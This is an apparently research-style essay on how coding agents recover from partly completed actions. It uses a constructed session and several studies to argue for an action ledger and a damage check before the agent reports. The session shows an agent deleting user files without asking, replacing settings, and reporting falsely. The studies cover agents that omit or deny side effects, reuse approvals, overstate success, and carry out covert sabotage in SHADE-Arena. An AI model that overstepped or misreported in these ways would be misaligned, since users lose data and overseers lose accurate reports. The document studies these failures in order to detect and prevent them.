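Many services don't accept idempotency keys. The new session can still see from the logged intention that repeating the action might create a duplicate. But if a search of the service finds nothing and the request might still be in progress, the only safe choice is to ask a person. Li's agents often did this when they had no way to check, and they caused duplicates in 13% of runs with faults. When they could check, the figure was about 30%, because they trusted searches that couldn't yet show the action.

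Keys can also expire. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that an expired key is no reason to try again, because expiry only means that the service no longer recognizes the earlier request. An agent that resumes a session after a weekend should check how long the service keeps its keys. The paper adds that the reply to a repeated key may be out of date. If a colleague has cancelled the invoice in the meantime, the service may still report that the invoice was sent.

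Approvals need the same care as payments. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to the moment after a manager had approved deleting one customer's data, and the agent then used the approval again for another customer. The reuse succeeded in both attempts when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the service also recorded used approvals. A handoff record should mark each approval as used or unused.

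Neither technique stops an agent from doing the wrong thing for the first time. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* estimates that about a quarter of recoveries from partly completed code left lasting harm, with an uncertainty range of 16% to 34%. In a third of the harmful cases in its sample, the agent deleted something or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

Call 23 was also a mistake the first time it ran, so a key would not have prevented the deletion. The call finished normally and its result was stored, so a search for unfinished calls would skip it. The second session can learn about the deletion only if someone passes on the entry for call 23.

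## Using the record to find damage before the final report

The best time to deal with call 23 is before the first session ends. The user is still waiting for a report, the agent can still ask questions, and nobody has built on the default settings yet. An agent whose harness keeps a ledger can work through it before it reports:

1. List every action that changed something, including the actions of subagents and of earlier sessions on the same task.
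2. Mark each effect that the user didn't request and each one that the harness can't reverse.
3. Inspect the targets of the marked effects as they are now, and find out what each change affected.
4. Restore anything for which an exact copy exists, and ask the user about the rest.
5. Write the report from the ledger and the results of the inspection.

The harness can start this check by holding back the final report when the agent proposes it. It can also do step 1 and half of step 2, because the ledger already records whether a copy exists. Deciding what the user requested takes judgment. A workable rule is to count an effect as requested if the user asked for it in a message or if the agent can't do the task without it.

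The agent should apply that rule to the user's own messages, because a summary may have changed the request. In the *Slipstream* trace from Chen and colleagues, compaction had dropped the limit on the task, so an agent that checked its edits against the summary would have found nothing wrong.

### The check at call 140

Suppose the ledger has 35 entries when the agent proposes its report. The marks apply to effects rather than commands, so call 23, which had two effects, takes up two rows.

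| Effect | Requested? | Reversible? | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 edits to tracked source files | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 builds that wrote to `build/` | Yes, the tests need them | Yes | No |
| Call 23 deleted `build/` | Yes, for the same reason | Yes | No |
| Call 23 deleted `settings.local` and `dev.db` | No | No | Yes |
| Call 120 created `settings.local` | No | Yes | Yes |

Only two paths need inspecting. `settings.local` is the file the agent wrote in call 120, and `dev.db` is missing. The harness has no copy of either original, so the agent can't restore either file and has to ask the user.

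Without the check, the agent writes its report from the summary and the last 50 calls:

```
The change is finished and all tests pass. The project had no
settings file, so I added settings.local with sensible defaults.
```

With the check, it can write this:

```
The change is finished. All tests pass, but I ran them with default
settings and not with yours.

I deleted two of your files, settings.local and dev.db. I ran `git clean -fdx` without asking you because I wanted a fresh build, and it removed them along with the old build. Git has no copy of either file.

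- settings.local now contains default values that I wrote.
- dev.db is still missing. If you start the application, it will
  create an empty one.

Do you have a backup of either file?
```

The second report still leaves out most of the 140 calls, as reports in ordinary sessions do. It also qualifies the test result, which had looked safe to report. The tests passed, but they ran without the user's configuration, so they don't show that the change works with it.

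The first report shows why the agent shouldn't write from the summary. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the compaction summary. After compaction, an agent can't tell which entries came from the environment and which the summarizer inferred. Hermes, an agent system, puts a notice above every summary to treat it as background reference. The notice may make the model more careful, but it can't supply the two missing file names.

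Step 4 requires exact copies because a bad repair can hide the damage. Call 120 was such a repair. If the agent had run the check right after call 23, it could have asked about the settings before replacing them. The check before the report is the last chance to find damage, but a harness that measures effects can run the same check after every irreversible action.

### Why a list of actions isn't a finding of damage

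The ledger entry for call 23 records that the command deleted a 3.1 MB database, but not whether anyone needed it. The user can recreate the database in seconds if the project has a script that fills `dev.db` with sample customers, but the loss is serious if the user spent three weeks entering test cases by hand.

Someone therefore has to work out what each marked change affected. For `dev.db`, the agent can search the code for the file's name, look for a script that creates the file, and check its modification time in the first file listing. If the script exists but the database last changed on the evening before the session, the user has probably added something that the script won't restore. This is still a guess, so the agent should ask the user about it in the report.

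The same reasoning can show that an action was harmless. Deleting `build/` removed 1,202 files, by far the most of any entry in the ledger, and did no harm. Ranking entries by size or file count would have put this deletion first.

Searching the finished report for the names of deleted files has the same limit as searching a summary for them. The search would catch that the first report leaves out `dev.db`, but it would miss that the sentence mentioning `settings.local` is false.

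### Damage in short database sessions

Kaya and colleagues measured how often agents fail to account for damage in runs short enough to stay in context. They gave small open models tasks such as freeing disk space or clearing out a staging environment, across nine database systems. The tasks contained hazards that the prompts didn't mention. A script determined what had happened in each trial by comparing the database before and after, without relying on the agent's account.

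In the main set, 739 trials caused damage, which included lost protected rows, dropped production tables and changes outside the task's scope. The script flagged a trial as lacking a usable account if the agent wrote no report, claimed nothing had changed, or named none of the changed objects.

| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Flagged as lacking a usable account | 172 of 739 (23.3%) |
| Flagged because there was no report | 123 of 739 (16.6%) |
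| Flagged among the reports that agents did write | 49 of 616 (8.0%) |
| Still missed or denied the change when the researchers read those 49 | 26 of 616 (4.2%) |

The script had wrongly flagged 23 reports. One of them named the dropped table and then correctly said another table was untouched. Counting all 23 as accurate leaves 149 damaging trials (20.2%) without a usable account.

These results count against the view that agents usually hide or miss damage in short runs. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that more than a quarter of damaging trials would lack a usable account, and the data didn't support it. In 123 of the 149 trials, the agent never got to report, and 122 of those trials stopped at the 15-turn limit.

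A ledger would help there without changing the model's behaviour. When an agent runs out of turns, the harness can send the user the list of irreversible changes. In this study, users would have received at least that list in 123 of the 149 cases.

The trials don't test memory over a long session. They lasted 26 seconds on average, and the models had a context of 16,384 tokens. The paper describes no compaction, and conversations that outgrew the context ended as errors. So in most of the trials where the agent did damage, the destructive statement was still in the prompt when it wrote its report.

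The 4.2% is also a lower bound, because the researchers didn't reread the reports that the script accepted. The script accepts any report that names a changed object, even if what the report says about that object is misleading. It would accept the first report in the constructed session, which names `settings.local`.

An agent can name a change without recognizing that it did damage. One task listed the five tables that the application used and told the agent to remove everything else. The list left out `orders_backup`, a copy of the orders table. Under default permissions, 392 trials ended with permanent loss. In 215 of those, only this backup was lost, and 154 of the 215 were in this task. An agent that reported "removed `orders_backup`, which the application doesn't use" would have described its action correctly without noticing that the backup was worth keeping. The study therefore shows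 that agents usually disclose what they changed, but it provides less evidence about whether they understood the consequences.

Kaya and colleagues tested models with 4 to 35 billion parameters and no frontier models. They advise operators to find what needs restoring by comparing the database's state before and after an incident instead of relying on the agent's report.

### Agents that noticed a problem and didn't report it

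Results from short runs look much worse when the problem is something the agent wasn't asked about. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simple data-processing task in a folder that also held a small Python file with the same name as a module in Python's standard library. When Python looks in the working folder first, an ordinary import loads this file instead of the real module. Programmers call this module shadowing. The planted file wrote a marker file to disk and passed the import on to the real module, so the task continued normally.

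The researchers ran 15 models six times each, for 90 trials. In half the trials, the agent's own code would typically import the shadowed module, and in the other half another library would. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. The planted code ran in 62 trials.

| What the agents did in those 62 trials | Trials |
|---|---|
| Expressed some awareness of the risk at any point | 46 (74%) |
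| Identified the shadowing explicitly | 28 (45%) |
| Mentioned the issue in the final report | 13 (21%) |
| Mentioned it but denied that the code had run | 3 (5%) |

In at least 33 trials (46 minus 13), an agent wrote something about the risk while it worked and then left it out of the report. The median trial took 11 steps, and the study mentions no compaction, so the agent's remark was usually only a few steps back. The agents may have considered the file irrelevant to a request for a data summary. Some may also have suspected a test, since the researchers counted expressing that suspicion as a sign of awareness.

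The three denials were false. In one, an agent running on GLM-5.3 claimed that the planted file had never run, but the monitor had recorded 19 executions. The agent may never have realized that its ordinary commands were running the file, because a library can import a module that the agent never names.

Kaya and colleagues found much better reporting, but their agents had to describe changes that were mostly deliberate, such as dropping a table. In the shadowing trials, the agents had to mention a side effect unrelated to the task. The deletion of `dev.db` was also unintended, so the shadowing study may be the better guide to what an agent would say about it, though that study tested whether agents mentioned a harmless marker file, not a loss.

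It also exposes a weakness in step 3 of the check. Six trials ended with the marker file deleted and four with it overwritten, so an inspection at the end would have found no sign that the planted code had run. In one trial, an agent replaced the marker with its own summary of the task. An append-only ledger keeps the creation and the deletion as separate entries if the file listings cover the folder where the marker appears. If a marked effect disappears before the inspection, the agent should find out how and still include the effect in the report.

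### False claims in everyday reports

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines reports from ordinary development work. A claim counts as unfaithful if the session's records contradict it or don't support it. The sessions came from SWE-chat, the collection in which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't measure false claims because their automatic judge was unreliable. For this study, one researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. The published scores for the paper's detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful.

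To find out what such claims are about, the researchers also classified 339 claims that the agent withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. A claim could fall into more than one category.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | "Done", although the agent had pushed its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | 14 pending tasks, when the folder listing showed ten |
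| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | A possible cause of silent audio presented as the established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | A fix "already on" a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Only 13 of the 339 claims (4%) were wrong about whether, when or how the agent had acted. Most of the others accompanied real work. For example, the agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before it pushed them to the wrong place. After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took a median of three more messages from the user, and one case in ten took at least nine.

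The classified claims all come from cases where a user noticed the problem. Users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a missing backup, so wrong claims about past actions may be more common than 4%. The 37% figure doesn't have this bias, because the researchers sampled those reports separately.

Neither figure includes omissions. In the first report on the constructed session, the sentence "The project had no settings file" is unfaithful because the output of call 23 contradicts it. The report also doesn't mention `dev.db`, but neither figure would count that. Yang, He and colleagues point out that rewarding only the avoidance of false claims would favour reports that leave things out.

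They also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the records from before the report. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model, given only a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims, found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A harness could run such a detector on the draft report after step 5 to look for false statements. The marked entries in the ledger would show what the report leaves out.

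The researchers suggest that reports state, for each claim of success, the version it applies to, the conditions of the check and anything still unverified. One agent tested a plugin's start-up with a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung at the next attempt. A better report would have described the limited test and added that the real start-up was still unchecked. The sentence about default settings in the second report above describes the limits of the tests in the same way.

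### What memory loss can explain

The ledger is a remedy for memory loss, so it matters how many of these failures come from memory at all.

| Failure | Could memory loss explain it? |
|---|---|
| 123 damaging database trials without a report | No. Almost all of these agents ran out of turns |
| 26 database reports that missed or denied a change | Not through compaction. The agent may have overlooked text in its context |
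| At least 33 shadowing trials with awareness but no mention | Probably not. The agent's remarks were recent |
| 16 shadowing trials without any recorded awareness | No. An agent can't forget what it never noticed |
| 235 claims that overstated success | Mostly not. The records never established the claimed result |
| 13 claims that misreported past actions | Possibly. SWE-chat includes long and compacted sessions |
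| The report at call 140 | Yes. The summary had removed both file names |

In the two studies of short runs, agents failed to report damage or risks even though the evidence was still in their context. A ledger may still help by putting the relevant line next to the report the agent is about to write. But if the agent leaves out a problem because it considers it unimportant, a second copy may not change what it reports. The instruction to report every marked effect, and a harness that enforces it, could matter more than the record.

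The overstated successes call for yet another remedy. Most of those agents knew what they had done but hadn't checked whether it worked, and a ledger shows only what an agent did.

The three studies don't separate sessions with compaction from those without, so none of this shows that memory loss is rare in long sessions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can also fail after compaction for unrelated reasons. Distinguishing those failures from ones caused by memory loss requires paired runs of the same task.

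### A ledger for a later auditor

If an agent may leave out what it knows, someone else can read the ledger. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested this for organizations that store their agents' transcripts and later need to check them against new rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user didn't mention. Rereading every transcript for every new rule takes a lot of tokens. Instead, one model reads each transcript once and writes a ledger without knowing what the rules will be. Another model later receives one rule and the ledger, but not the transcript, and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

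The researchers used 900 transcripts from three benchmarks. τ-bench and τ²-bench simulate customer service. In the third, SHADE-Arena, the agent secretly carried out a harmful side task in half of the 300 runs, so its own report would have been unreliable. They measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that a rule-breaking run gets a higher suspicion score than one that follows the rule. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

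The table shows results for ledgers written as a detailed account in prose. The same 12-billion-parameter model did all the reading.

| Rules | Ledger | Full transcript | Tokens read per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, rules that combine several facts | 0.777 | 0.706 | 2,100 or 30,000 |
| One of these: no email to anyone the user didn't mention | 0.840 | 0.591 | 2,100 or 30,000 |
| τ-bench, rules about a single action | 0.938 | 0.830 | 1,200 or 4,200 |
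| Sabotage by agents that operate a computer | 0.770 | 0.896 | 2,100 or 17,000 |

Checks using the ledger were significantly more accurate than checks using the transcript on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four. Checking a SHADE-Arena run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 with the transcript. For a single rule, the ledger took slightly more tokens than the transcript.

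The rule about unmentioned recipients resembles the "not requested" mark in step 2, since both compare an action with the user's words. A script-extracted list of tool calls and identifiers, which left out the user's messages, was near chance on this rule (0.480). The list did better than the prose ledger on τ-bench's rules about single actions (0.963), where the logs recorded each call's arguments. Both results support giving each ledger entry a field that links it to the user's message.

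Adding the full log to the ledger lowered accuracy on SHADE-Arena's combined rules from 0.777 to 0.691. When the researchers instead gave the model the full transcript and told it to list the relevant actions before deciding, the ledger's advantage was no longer significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from listing the actions first, which is also the first step of the check before the report.

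The ledgers failed when they left out information needed to check a rule. For agents that operate a computer, this evidence was mostly in file contents and long command outputs. On two rules about the content of messages, including one against sharing private information, the ledger scored 0.127 lower than the transcript. In τ²-bench, where the customer also uses tools, ledgers often didn't record whether the agent or the customer had acted, which caused most of the false alarms on one rule.

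The ledger's format also affected how much detail it kept. An untrained model filling in a ledger with fixed sections reduced ten purchases to one line and lost an amount that a spending rule needed. In a count of 611 actions, 30% of its entries kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action, compared with 71% in the prose ledgers. Even the prose ledgers therefore separated or lost that detail for more than a quarter of the actions. A harness that fills in these fields from the tool call itself avoids much of this loss.

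Every later check will miss anything the ledger omits, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise organizations to keep the transcripts and have a person read them before any serious decision. They didn't test agents that try to mislead the model that writes the ledger. In the constructed session, an auditor could use the entry for call 23 to find the deletion weeks later, but by then the user may have thrown away the backup that contained `dev.db`.

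### The missing experiment

No study found so far directly tests whether a ledger helps an agent notice its own damage after compaction. The improvements in task success with explicit records came from agents that still had their history. *Does an Agent's History Tell You When Compaction Will Hurt?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) has the closest design. It used a public set of 590 points at which a harness had compacted an agent's context in AppWorld. At each point, the agent had continued once with its full context and once with the summary. The study counted failed or repeated calls in the next few actions, which would not register the loss of `dev.db`.

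A direct test could use the same kind of fork:

1. Record a session in which a routine command destroys something that the task doesn't need, as call 23 did. The command's output names what was lost, but the final state of the environment gives no sign of it.
2. Stop the session after the damage and copy its context and environment four times.
3. Compact two of the copies, using the same summary for both, since summaries of one history vary.
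4. Give one copy of each pair the ledger, and the other an equally long text about something irrelevant in the same place.
5. Tell all four agents to check for unintended damage before they report, and let them finish the task.

| Copy | History | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full | Ledger |
| B | Full | Irrelevant text |
| C | Summary | Ledger |
| D | Summary | Irrelevant text |

The irrelevant text controls for prompt length and the position of the addition. The agents must not have access to the stored transcript, or those in B and D could look up the deletion there. An agent counts as detecting the damage if, in or before its final report, it says what was lost and that its own action caused it. Graders should score this without knowing which copy they are reading. Some sessions should contain no damage, because otherwise an agent that apologizes for a deletion in every session would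 get a perfect score.

Comparing C and D would answer the main question. If the ledger helps in that comparison but not between A and B, it replaces information that compaction removed. If it helps equally in both, it works mainly as a reminder. If it helps in neither, the agents may be reading the list without working out what each action affected.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose agents detect the damage in 50% of runs with irrelevant text and 70% with the ledger. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

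n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

runs, or about 360 for all four arms. A smaller effect would need many more. To detect a drop like the one Fayyazi and colleagues found with the true activity log, from 80% to 71%, an experiment would need about 350 runs per arm.

It also takes more runs to show that the ledger helps more after compaction than before. If the detection rate is 50% in arm D and 70% in the other three arms, the calculation gives about 170 runs per arm.

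The runs should come from many different tasks. In the database study, three runs of the same task with the same model all had the same outcome, permanent loss or none, in 94 to 96% of cases. If detection is equally repeatable, running 30 tasks three times each would provide little more information than running them once, so 90 different tasks, each with its own planted loss, would be a much stronger test.
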